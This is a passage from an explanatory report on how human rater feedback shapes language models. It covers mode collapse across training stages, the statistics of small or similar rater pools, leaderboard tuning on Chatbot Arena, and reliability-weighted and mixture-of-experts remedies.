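| GPT-4o | Open-ended | 11.0% | 8.7% |

Both models are old, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that more capable models gained more from verbalized sampling. The two studies also measured different things. A list of varied but poor answers scores well on variety but badly on Liu, Xu and colleagues' measure. Still, much of the benefit seems to come from asking for many answers, which lets the model see what it has already written and avoid repeating it.

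Liu, Xu and colleagues found that answers got worse as a list went on, and that listed answers to open-ended questions could be about a third as long as answers given one at a time.

The method has also worked on characters' names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had models write stories with blanks for the names, then propose several sets of names with probabilities. This cut repetition by 89%. Keeping a running count of names already used and steering away from the common ones lowered the chance of a shared name from 7.3% to 0.4%. Banning the overused names mostly made the models overuse others. The experiment didn't test plain lists of names, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities helped.

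These results show that trained models can still produce much of the variety they seem to have lost, but not that raters caused the loss. Any training that made a model favour one answer to a single request would leave the same variety to recover.

### Variety lost before any comparisons

The first well-known report of mode collapse, from 2022, concerned OpenAI's text-davinci-002. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explains that OpenAI trained this model to imitate highly rated outputs and did not use RLHF, which early commentators had blamed for the collapse. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in OpenAI's RLHF models. Raters still had some influence on the model, because their scores determined which outputs it imitated.

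Developers of some open models release a copy after each stage of training, so researchers can see where variety disappears. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared these copies for two 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. They generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. Zhang, Yu and colleagues similarly measured variety in poems by Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model. The table shows the variety left after each stage, as a share of the original model's.

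| Model | After training on example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | 38% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 62% | 39% |
| Tulu 3 (poems) | 46% | 24% |

In all three cases, most of the loss of variety came from training on example answers, before any training on comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues think the source of the examples matters. Olmo 3 Think learned from the answers of only two AI models and lost the most variety at this stage, while the Instruct version learned from a broader mix.

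Human raters also had little direct part in Olmo 3's preference training. Its developers made many of the preference pairs by treating a stronger model's answer as better than a weaker model's, and had GPT models judge others. Human taste could have influenced the training only indirectly, through the models that wrote and judged the answers.

Researchers can sometimes trace a model's repetition to particular documents. One open model repeatedly wrote about a character called Elias and a lighthouse. Hamilton and Mimno, cited by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, traced this to 3,053 stories in the model's later training data.

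In other measurements, more of the change came at the preference stage. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured the share of questions on which a model gave ten answers that all meant the same thing. In one model, the share rose from 0% to 1.5% after training on example answers, and to 4.0% after DPO. But in an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, it was only 0.5% after all the training, even though the larger Tulu 3 had lost three-quarters of its variety on poems. The questions were factual, so ten matching answers may just mean that the model knows the answer.

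Nik Khah and Bahreini studied short stories written by two families of 7-billion-parameter models. When scored by a model from the other family, the stories became 9% more predictable in one family and 25% in the other after training on example answers, with no further increase after DPO, a form of preference training. When scored by the fully trained model of the same family, they became more predictable at both stages. Preference training may therefore strengthen a family's own habits without making its writing more predictable in general.

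Losing variety isn't always bad. On one set of programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that over 90% of Olmo 3's loss of variety disappeared when they compared only correct programs, so training had mostly reduced the variety among incorrect ones. On stories, an AI judge preferred the trained models' work to the original model's more than 97% of the time. But the variety in 16 stories fell from the equivalent of about 6.9 completely different stories to 2.6, even though the trained models used a wider vocabulary.

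### When optimisation does the narrowing

Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model's output even when the raters are unbiased. A low β, the weight on the KL penalty, magnifies a small error in the reward model's scores just as it magnifies a slight preference among raters.

A perfectly fair reward doesn't guarantee varied output. When two answers earn the same reward, the ideal policy keeps the starting model's odds between them, so if the starting model strongly favoured one, the ideal policy does too. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) concludes that the usual training objective leads to collapse under common settings, including a weak KL penalty and equal rewards, whichever algorithm a developer uses. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes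 collapse to maximising average reward. On this view, the KL penalty only counteracts collapse, and developers have to tune it carefully.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this in toy models whose outputs passed or failed an automatic check. At a β of 0.02, all eight starting models ended up passing almost every time (99.6% on average) but produced very few different outputs. The ideal policy would have kept the original mix of passing outputs, but the models were apparently too simple to represent it and produced only a few safe ones.

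Larger models don't always collapse this way. Karouzos and colleagues tested versions of Olmo 3 that went straight to reinforcement learning with automatic checks, without training on example answers or preferences. These versions kept 93% of the original variety on average, but they were much less capable, solving 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems compared with 93% for Olmo 3 Think.

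Training on example answers doesn't necessarily make a model's output less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) shows that training on a limited number of examples can leave a model either too repetitive or too varied, depending on the model and the data. The study compared four small chat models with people on survey questions and programming problems. Before further training, three of the four typically repeated survey answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as expected from the survey data. On programming, some models' solutions were too alike, while others varied more than people's. With enough human answers in the training data, both the models that had varied too little and those that had varied too much moved towards the human level.

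That fits the Olmo 3 results. A model trained on many people's answers can learn how much people vary, but one trained on answers from two AI models learns their narrower range.

### How much is due to raters?

Human raters probably contribute to mode collapse, but the evidence doesn't support calling them the main cause. In the three training runs in the table of stages, preference training accounts for 6% to 38% of the variety lost by the end of that stage. Typicality bias can explain only part of that loss, because optimisation also exaggerates majority tastes, errors in the reward model and real differences in quality. For Olmo 3, the judgements didn't come directly from people.

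The share could be larger in commercial chatbots, whose developers buy many human comparisons and publish little about their training. Raters can also make a model's output less varied earlier in training, by choosing which example answers it imitates. The experiment with balanced comparisons described in the previous section would show how much typicality bias matters, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues only measured the bias in existing data.

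If the bias toward familiar text does matter, hiring a wider range of raters won't necessarily help. A broader pool can add tastes that a narrow one lacks, but it would still have any preference that all people share. Different texts might benefit from that preference, because a joke that is familiar to raters in Chicago may be new to raters in Kuala Lumpur.

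## What does a model miss when few or similar people rate it?

A model learns the habits of a few individuals when the rater pool is too small, and it misses some groups' tastes entirely when the raters are too similar. A pool of twenty graduates from one city would have both problems. Hiring another 500 graduates from the same city would average out individual quirks, but the model would still learn nothing about what anyone else likes.

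### What 10,000 judgements are worth

Ten thousand judgements from 20 people say much less about the public than 10,000 judgements from 10,000 people, because one person's judgements resemble one another. Someone who likes long replies tends to like them in every comparison. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, which is the number of independent judgements that would give an equally precise average:

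effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the total number of judgements, m is the number from each rater, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variance in judgements that comes from differences between raters. If ρ is 0, raters have no personal habits and every judgement counts in full, but if ρ is 1, each rater always gives the same answer, so a second judgement from the same person adds nothing.

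Even at a ρ of 0.05, raters differ noticeably. If they choose the longer reply half the time on average, their personal rates have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so about two-thirds of raters choose it between 39% and 61% of the time. The table shows how much information 10,000 judgements provide at this and two other values of ρ.

| Raters | Judgements each | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.20 |
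|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 1,670 | 385 | 99 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,030 | 1,680 | 481 |
| 500 | 20 | 8,400 | 5,130 | 2,080 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

At a ρ of 0.05, 20 raters can estimate how often the public prefers longer replies to within about five percentage points, and 500 raters can estimate it to within 1.4. Asking the same 20 people for more judgements barely helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of raters divided by ρ, which here is 400.

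A developer can estimate ρ if it has recorded which rater made each judgement. Suppose each rater has judged 136 randomly assigned pairs, and the rates at which raters chose the longer reply have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. Removing the effect of chance leaves √(12² − 4.3²), or 11.2 points, of real difference between raters, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.05.

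The next table applies that value to four public datasets. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the sizes of three of them. For the fourth, MultiPref, the table uses Ferrara and colleagues' figures, which exclude ties.

| Dataset | Raters | Judgements | Average per rater | Effective sample size if ρ is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | 169,352 | 1,473 | 2,270 |
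| MultiPref | 227 | 30,847 | 136 | 3,980 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 | 14,600 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 | 55,700 |

HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection, has six times as many judgements as PRISM but would be worth less than a sixth as much. This calculation is rough because it assumes that everyone in a dataset made the same number of judgements, and unequal shares would lower the result. ρ also depends on the question, and may be near zero when raters choose between a program that runs and one that crashes, but much higher when they choose between two tones of voice. Outsiders can't estimate ρ for HH-RLHF because the public data doesn't show which rater made which judgement.

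The same arithmetic limits how well a reward model's performance in training predicts its performance on the public. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, prove an upper limit on the gap between a given model's average loss on its training data and its average loss across all users. With many raters, the main part of that limit is

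√[2g × (W/m + B) / k]

where k is the number of raters, m is the number of judgements from each, W is how much the loss varies among one person's judgements, B is how much the average loss varies from person to person, and g depends on how certain the guarantee has to be. As m grows, W/m shrinks towards zero, but B/k stays the same however many judgements each person gives. The quantity (W/m + B)/k is in fact the total variance divided by the effective sample size.

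For a fixed number of judgements, the limit is lowest when every judgement comes from a different person. Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be feasible, and once recruitment costs money it isn't even the best use of a budget. The best number of judgements per rater is then

m = √[(cost of recruiting a rater / cost of a judgement) × (1 − ρ) / ρ]

If recruiting and training a rater costs $50, each judgement costs $1 and ρ is 0.05, each rater should make about 31 judgements. A budget of $10,000 then pays for 123 raters, whose combined judgements are equivalent to about 1,530 independent ones. With 20 raters, the same budget pays for 9,000 judgements, but these are equivalent to only 384 independent ones. With one judgement per rater, it pays for only 196 judgements, and no rater's habits can be measured.

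### Testing on people the model hasn't learned from

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out of its training data. If the same raters made those comparisons, the model scores higher for having learned their habits. Suppose the public is evenly split between long and short replies, but 20 raters happen to choose the longer one 53% of the time, which is well within the margin of error above. A reward model that learns this leaning will agree with those raters on 53% of new pairs, but with other people on only 50%.

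A test with held-out raters shows the difference. The developer removes all of certain raters' work from the training data, trains the model on the rest, and tests it on the removed work. The developer then compares the result with that of an ordinary test of the same size.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested models on examples from workers whose writing was left out of training, using three language-understanding datasets. The workers wrote questions and sentences instead of judging outputs. In OpenBookQA, 84 workers wrote 5,457 science questions, and one of them wrote 24%. When the researchers held out five of the less productive workers at a time, the model's accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than in an ordinary test across the five groups tested.

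Geva and colleagues tested whether those workers had simply written harder questions. They held out each of the most productive workers in turn, then moved 10% to 30% of that worker's examples into the training data while keeping the training set the same size. Accuracy on the worker's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and in a second dataset, CommonsenseQA. Harder questions would not explain this gain, so the model must have been learning how each worker wrote.

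The effect was weak in the third dataset, MNLI. Accuracy on held-out groups was between 4.6 points lower and 2.5 points higher than in an ordinary test, and adding a worker's own examples made hardly any difference. MNLI has over 400,000 examples from 380 workers, with the work spread more evenly among them. CommonsenseQA's results for held-out groups were also mixed, so a small group of workers doesn't always cause a large drop in accuracy.

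Comparisons probably carry less of a rater's personal style than written questions do, since the rater only picks A or B. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT reward models on data from four-fifths of their raters and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training data. All the raters had been recruited and screened in the same way, so this small drop shows only that the models did not rely heavily on individual quirks.

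Barreto and colleagues tested reward models on 500 simulated users who had not contributed to training. Each user liked or disliked 13 features of a reply, such as its length or number of adverbs. The researchers' own model, which adjusts to each user after a few examples, predicted new users' choices better when more raters had contributed to its training. The simulated users never made mistakes or changed their minds, so the experiment illustrates the theory but doesn't show how large the effect is among people.

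### Who the raters are

Testing on held-out raters can't reveal a preference that is missing from the whole pool. Suppose a model's users come equally from two groups. The first group prefers reply A to reply B 70% of the time and the second prefers it 30% of the time, so users overall are evenly split. If 90% of the raters come from the first group, A wins 66% of comparisons. With a β of 0.1, ideal training would take a model that was equally likely to give either reply and make it about 760 times as likely to give A as B. Collecting a million judgements from the same pool wouldn't change this, and the results of a test on new raters from that pool would look excellent.

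Few datasets record enough about their raters to check for this. HH-RLHF is entirely in English, and its developers didn't balance its 115 raters by age, gender or ethnicity. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to do better in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruiting 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and score their replies. They matched their British and American samples to census data and ran 33 separate country studies elsewhere, so that the countries with the most active online workers wouldn't dominate. Even so, all the raters were English speakers recruited through one site, and the researchers acknowledge that the pool skews White, Western and educated.

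Community Alignment, from Meta, covers fewer countries in more depth. Its raters live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of their comparisons are in languages other than English. A subset of 2,215 raters is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country. The subset isn't necessarily representative in other ways, because it isn't matched on education and everyone in it has chosen to do paid labelling work.

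### What happens when the mix of raters changes

In PRISM, the ranking of models depended on where the raters came from. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the US, Llama 7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because they are highlights from many comparisons and the order of the top ten models also changed between random samples of 100 participants. Participants also chose their own topics, and Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but less well when participants could ask about anything. A region whose participants preferred different subjects would therefore rank the models differently even if tastes were the same everywhere.

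Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the American sample, found each group's favourite model, and checked how the rest of the sample had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that others liked less. Groups of 100 men made worse choices for the whole sample than mixed groups of 100.

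The models chosen by groups of 100 white participants seemed slightly better for the sample as a whole than those chosen by representative groups, but worse for participants who weren't white. The average across all users can therefore improve while a minority is worse off, and a developer who looks only at the average won't notice. Even the most popular model was the American participants' first choice only 45% of the time when its reply was compared with up to three others.

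Those simulations involved choosing between finished models. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on different groups' feedback. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. They then used DPO to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups, and scored the results with GPT-4o-mini.

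| Feedback compared | Quality scored | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +4.9 points |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +4.6 points |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −3.5 points |

All three differences are statistically significant, but on a 100-point scale they are small compared with the effect of some technical choices. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 15.8 for training on the majority's rating for each reply. This 8.4-point gap is more than twice the effect of replacing men's feedback with women's, although some of the gap may come from the larger number of training examples when every rating is used.

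In the experiment, changing the raters changed the model by a few points on the quality they had rated, with no significant effect on the other quality. This does not show that feedback from white or liberal raters makes models more emotionally aware by a neutral standard, because GPT-4o-mini scored every group's model. Its scores matched human experts' judgments 85% of the time, but they still represent a single standard. Conservative and Black participants had rated the same replies as more emotionally aware than liberal and white participants did. Perhaps they approved of replies that GPT-4o-mini would score lower, and the models learned to write such replies.

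### When the answers are too alike

Even a varied pool of raters can't express a preference for a reply they aren't shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, a religious rater can only pick the least unsatisfactory.

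To find out how common this is, the researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the five Community Alignment countries. Participants chose between replies that expressed opposite values on two scales, one running from traditional and religious to secular and the other from security to self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both scales. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all of their replies fell on the secular, self-expressive side. Only 41% of people scored at least as secular and as self-expressive as the lowest-scoring model.

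The survey probably exaggerates how much people differ. Each participant answered 20 prompts, about 14 of them on these two scales, so a person's position on each scale rests on about seven choices. Even people choosing at random would have spread out around the middle, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. But random choices can't explain why the models all leaned the same way. When a model wrote four replies to a prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional reply and 30% included one that emphasised security.

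Training on such sets teaches a model little about the values missing from them, whoever the raters are. Using PRISM's prompts, the researchers had an AI judge always choose the reply that best expressed one particular value, as if every rater held it. Models trained on these choices beat their original versions on that value only about half the time, even when the replies came from 21 different models. When a single model wrote four deliberately different replies to each prompt, the trained models won about 70% to 90% of the time. PRISM's wide recruitment therefore solved only part of the problem, which is why Community Alignment used deliberately varied replies.

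### How well traits predict a judgement

A rater's age, gender or politics is often a weak predictor of what that person will choose. Ali and colleagues tested whether gender, age, politics and ethnicity affected ratings of each of the five qualities they studied, and found no significant effect in 13 of the 20 combinations. Ratings of helpfulness, the quality closest to what raters judge in an ordinary comparison, varied with age but not with gender, politics or ethnicity.

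Members of the same group also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ratings was 0.38 among women and among men, and ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. If each group had its own settled standards, its members should have agreed much more.

PRISM participants with different identities also overlapped in the topics they chose. Kirk and colleagues tested for links between identity and topic, and only 11% were significant, at a threshold where chance alone would produce about 1%. In one cluster of near-identical prompts, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists.

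Traits can matter much more on particular political questions. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the pollster Merdeka Center, which asked young Malaysians whether the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous groups) should keep special privileges or everyone should be treated equally. The national sample split 49% to 48%. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment. Still, someone guessing a Malay respondent's view from ethnicity alone would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

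The mix of raters can matter even when a rater's group barely predicts individual choices, because training can magnify small differences. Suppose one group chooses the more formal of two replies 55% of the time and another chooses it 45% of the time. Knowing a rater's group raises the accuracy of guessing their choice from 50% to only 55%. Yet, as in the earlier example of reply length, ideal training at a β of 0.1 would make a model trained on the first group's ratings give the formal reply 88% of the time, and one trained on the second group's ratings 12% of the time. Ali and colleagues measured differences of three to five points, which suggests that the effect in real training runs is often much smaller.

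Demographic traits only weakly predict how people rate replies, which is a reason not to rely on demographic quotas. A pool can match the census and still lack people with a particular sense of humour. The model that learned to predict *New Yorker* voters, for example, was fitted to an audience defined by its reading habits. Developers who want to know whose tastes are missing may learn more from comparing how people judge replies than from counting their ages and nationalities.

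### Tuning a model to a leaderboard's voters

Public leaderboards show what can happen when many developers seek the approval of one pool of raters. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, began in 2023 as an academic project. Visitors type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site then uses the Bradley-Terry model to compute a ranking from the votes. By 27 May 2025 it had collected more than three million votes on over 400 models, according to LMArena's leaderboard policy.

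These voters decide for themselves whether to take part. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) write in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the pool leans towards software developers, which may favour puzzles and mathematics problems. A released sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. The pool also changes, so a model's score depends partly on when people voted on it. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025.

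PRISM's participants ranked models differently from Chatbot Arena's voters. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and smaller open models such as Zephyr 7B did better. The different raters may not be the only reason, because the conversations differed too. PRISM steered people towards values and controversial topics, while Arena receives many coding questions. PRISM also told its models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, which removed most of the advantage that longer replies have with raters.

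Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain from Arena's data by training three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of training examples that came from the site.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard is a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, and the win rate is against Llama 3.1 8B. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly, which the researchers present as a sign of tuning to Arena at the expense of general quality. However, GPT-4o judged the replies instead of Arena's voters, and MMLU doesn't measure whether other people would like the model. The experiment is better evidence that training on Arena's kind of prompt improves results on similar prompts than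 that the model learned the voters' tastes. Such training helps partly because prompts recur, since 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month.

A developer can also tune a model to a rater pool without training on the pool's votes, by submitting many versions and publishing the one that voters like best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private models from Meta on the site before the company released Llama 4 in April 2025. The Llama 4 model Maverick then reached second place, which puzzled users because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. The version on the leaderboard was "optimized for conversationality" and differed from the one available to users, according to a 2025 press report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

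Some of the benefit of submitting many versions is luck. If 27 equally good models each receive a score with a margin of error of 20 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead is small, since the leading model wins only about 53% of its contests. When the versions really differ, choosing the winner also selects the traits these particular voters reward.

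The site's operators disputed parts of the study. Singh and colleagues had submitted two identical models, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. That is correct, but choosing the higher of two noisy scores still biases the result upwards. Arena also said that any developer could submit as many versions as it had capacity to test, and that larger developers naturally submitted more. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

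LMArena said in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it planned improvements after talking to the researchers, and it updated its leaderboard policy within a month of the study. Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, still lists rater bias, fairness and the difficulty of explaining why a model won among the problems of such leaderboards. Singh and colleagues had proposed publishing every score and limiting each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Those rules would make it harder to tune a model to Arena's voters, but they wouldn't change who votes.

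## Which remedies work, and what does each leave unsolved?

Remedies for random error usually make raters' judgements more alike. This is inappropriate when raters disagree because their tastes differ, and it doesn't capture the views of people the developer never asked. Most proposed remedies help with at least one problem, but several make another worse.

### Clearer questions, ties and repeated items

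Some disagreement disappears when the developer asks raters a better question. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), a survey of research on labelling toxic posts, describes a framework for finding design flaws in a subjective task when agreement is low, so that the developer can fix them before collecting labels at scale. Liu and colleagues used separate criteria for each comparison. An AI model drafted a note on what the user wanted and how to choose between the replies, and human raters corrected the notes for the pairs they judged.

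Criteria like these work best when the user's aim determines which response is better. A guideline to prefer wordplay would make raters agree more about jokes, but only by replacing their tastes with its author's.

Raters also need a way to record that they have no preference. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) estimated how many pairs in two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, were really ties. Combining the votes gave ties on about 12% of pairs in each dataset. After allowing for raters' habits, the estimates rose to 29% for MultiPref and 32% for HelpSteer2. Some of these pairs may instead have split raters into two camps. A tie button would help distinguish these cases, because indifferent raters would press it while raters with opposing preferences would still choose.

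Repeated items help because a single judgement rarely reveals whether the rater made a mistake. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate how little it reveals. Suppose a developer somehow knows the true score gap *d* between two replies, and any recorded choice is as likely as not to be the wrong way round. The best possible guess about whether it is reversed is then wrong with probability

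1 / [1 + exp(|d|)]

The guess is wrong a quarter of the time for a pair that splits raters 75 to 25, where the gap is 1.10, and half the time for an even split. Finding every reversed label among 30,000 comparisons would require gaps of at least about ln 30,000, or 10.3. At that gap, honest raters would pick the worse reply only about once in 30,000 choices, and few pairs of jokes divide raters that unevenly.

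No algorithm can solve this problem with only one judgement per item. Having the same rater judge the same pair again provides some of the missing information, but it uses money that could have paid for a judgement on a new pair.

Of these steps, only wider recruitment can add preferences that the current raters lack. The new raters' preferences will show only if the replies they judge differ enough. New raters also add disagreement, so the benefit depends on how the developer uses their judgements.

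### Giving reliable raters more weight

One approach is to trust some raters more than others. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate each rater's reliability while they train the model, in four steps:

1. Give every rater the same starting reliability η, such as 0.9. This is the assumed chance that a recorded choice matches the true preference.
2. Calculate a confidence w in each choice. If the model being trained gives probability p that the chosen reply is better, then w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].
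3. Train on the recorded choice with weight w and on the opposite choice with weight 1 − w.
4. Move each rater's reliability towards the average confidence in that rater's choices, and go back to step 2.

Ordinary DPO moves the model towards a recorded choice with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that choice, so the least likely choices have the most effect. Reliability weights change the factor to w − p, where w is the rater's reliability. The table shows the difference for a rater with a reliability of 0.9.

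| Model's probability for the rater's choice | Confidence in the choice | Pull in ordinary DPO | Pull with reliability weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 2% | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.14 |

Cao and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, which records who made each judgement. They scored the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge to compare a model's replies with reference replies and adjusts the score for length. Reliability weights raised the score from 36.7 to 41.1 for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8 to 31.8 for Mistral 7B. A second AI judge found similar gains, so they don't depend on one judge's biases, but no people rated the results.

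Huang and colleagues' method also improved DPO on MultiPref, raising Llama-3-8B's score on the same test from 35.6 to 38.3. Most of the gain came from re-estimating the labels and dropping the inferred ties, which gave 37.5 without further weighting. Giving less weight to disputed pairs without re-estimating the labels raised the score only to 35.8. With Qwen2.5-7B, the full method raised the AlpacaEval score by about one point but lowered the ArenaHard score by about the same amount.

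It is less clear that these methods work by identifying unreliable raters. RE-PO's largest gain for DPO, from 28.5 to 35.5 with Mistral 7B, came on data with no rater records, which Cao and colleagues treated as if one rater had labeled it all. HelpSteer2 has no rater records either, so Huang and colleagues used each vote's position in the data as a stand-in for a rater, and still improved on DPO's length-adjusted scores. Softening every label by the same amount gained only 1.2 points in the Mistral test, so the choice of which labels to soften seems to matter. But other starting values for reliability gave scores of 30.9 to 31.4, so more than half of the seven-point gain depended on that setting.

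The evidence that these remedies work is strongest for random error. When Cao and colleagues reversed labels at random, the method's reliability estimates closely tracked the true rates. Luo and colleagues give each comparison its own weight, without using rater records. Their model's win rate didn't fall as they increased the share of reversed labels from 10% to 30%.

Labeling mistakes that follow a pattern are harder to correct. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed labels based on reply length, so that shorter replies seemed better. When at least 20% of labels were reversed, an existing method designed to withstand label errors did worse than ordinary DPO, though the paper's own method declined more gradually. The existing method probably did worse because a model that has learned the pattern starts to treat correct labels as mistakes. Biases that raters share could distort reliability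 weights in the same way.

### How a minority can look unreliable

RE-PO assumes that every comparison has one true preference. A rater with an unusual taste therefore looks like a rater who makes mistakes.

Suppose the model has learned the majority's taste in jokes and gives the majority's favourite an 80% chance of being better. One rater sincerely prefers the other kind of joke and always chooses it. The table shows that rater's reliability in each round, assuming that the model's probabilities stay the same and that each round sets reliability equal to the previous round's confidence.

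| Round | Rater's reliability | Confidence in each choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Once reliability falls below 0.5, the pull becomes negative. From the third round on, each vote for the rater's favourite pushes the model away from it, even though the rater has made no mistakes.

The example is extreme because this rater judges only jokes that divide people. If the rater agreed with the majority on half of the pairs, their reliability would settle at 0.5 and their votes would have no effect, even on the uncontroversial pairs. RE-PO also changes reliability gradually during real training, but in the same direction.

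On MultiPref, RE-PO gave most raters high reliability scores and a persistent minority much lower ones. Cao and colleagues describe the low scorers as noisy. Some probably were, but others may have preferred different replies, since the earlier study of MultiPref attributed most disagreements to taste. Huang and colleagues traced the very lowest scores from their own method to raters having judged too few pairs for a stable estimate.

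*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reliability scores identify careless participants or dissenters. It used two datasets that recorded which participants had failed quality checks. In one, 123 people, 19 of whom had failed, rated the safety of 350 items. In the other, 207 crowdworkers, 40 of whom had failed, answered a survey about their work. The researchers ranked participants with three common scoring methods and removed the lowest scorers.

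On the survey, no method classified participants more accurately than removing nobody. On the safety ratings, two of the three methods did, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of people. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5%, because beyond that every method moved the average answers further from those of genuine participants.

The methods for detecting careless raters often failed because they relied on careless people answering at random. Most careless participants were hard to tell from genuine ones, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. Someone who always clicks the most common answer can seem more reliable than a thoughtful person with an unusual view. Developers can reduce this problem in comparisons by shuffling the order of the replies, because a rater who always clicks the first one will then agree with others only by chance.

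Reliability weights would be safer if estimated only from questions with a right answer or from repeated items, and not from how often a rater disagrees with others about taste.

### Rewards that allow for different tastes

A developer can design a reward model to allow for disagreement among raters instead of giving some raters less weight. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated robots, using real people's comparisons of short clips. Its reward model contains four scoring networks, called experts, on a shared base. For each clip, a fifth network, the gate, assigns the experts weights that add up to one. The clip's score is the weighted average of the experts' scores.

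On six movement tasks, the robots' average performance rose from 77.4 with one expert to a reported 84.3 with four, although the six published scores average 83.5. The researchers also varied the pool from 10 raters to 100 while keeping the number of comparisons the same. With 10 raters, PrefMoE and the single-expert version performed about equally. As the pool grew, the single-expert version got worse while PrefMoE stayed nearly level. Recruiting more widely can therefore make an ordinary reward model worse when the added raters have different standards.

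But PrefMoE's gate receives the clip and no information about the rater, so if two people disagree about the same pair, the model still gives one answer for both. It can learn that people care about balance in one situation and speed in another, but not that one person always cares more about balance. The robots' official task scores also measured success, not how satisfied the different raters were. These experiments don't show that the method would work for jokes.

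A distributional reward predicts the share of people who would choose each reply. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains AI judges to match such shares. This records a 60–40 split, but the developer needs many raters to measure the split accurately. If 60% of the population prefers one joke to another, the share in a random sample of *m* people has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / m), which is 15 percentage points for 10 people and 5 points for 100. The share also doesn't show whether the 40% made mistakes or had different tastes, and the chatbot still has to choose which joke to tell.

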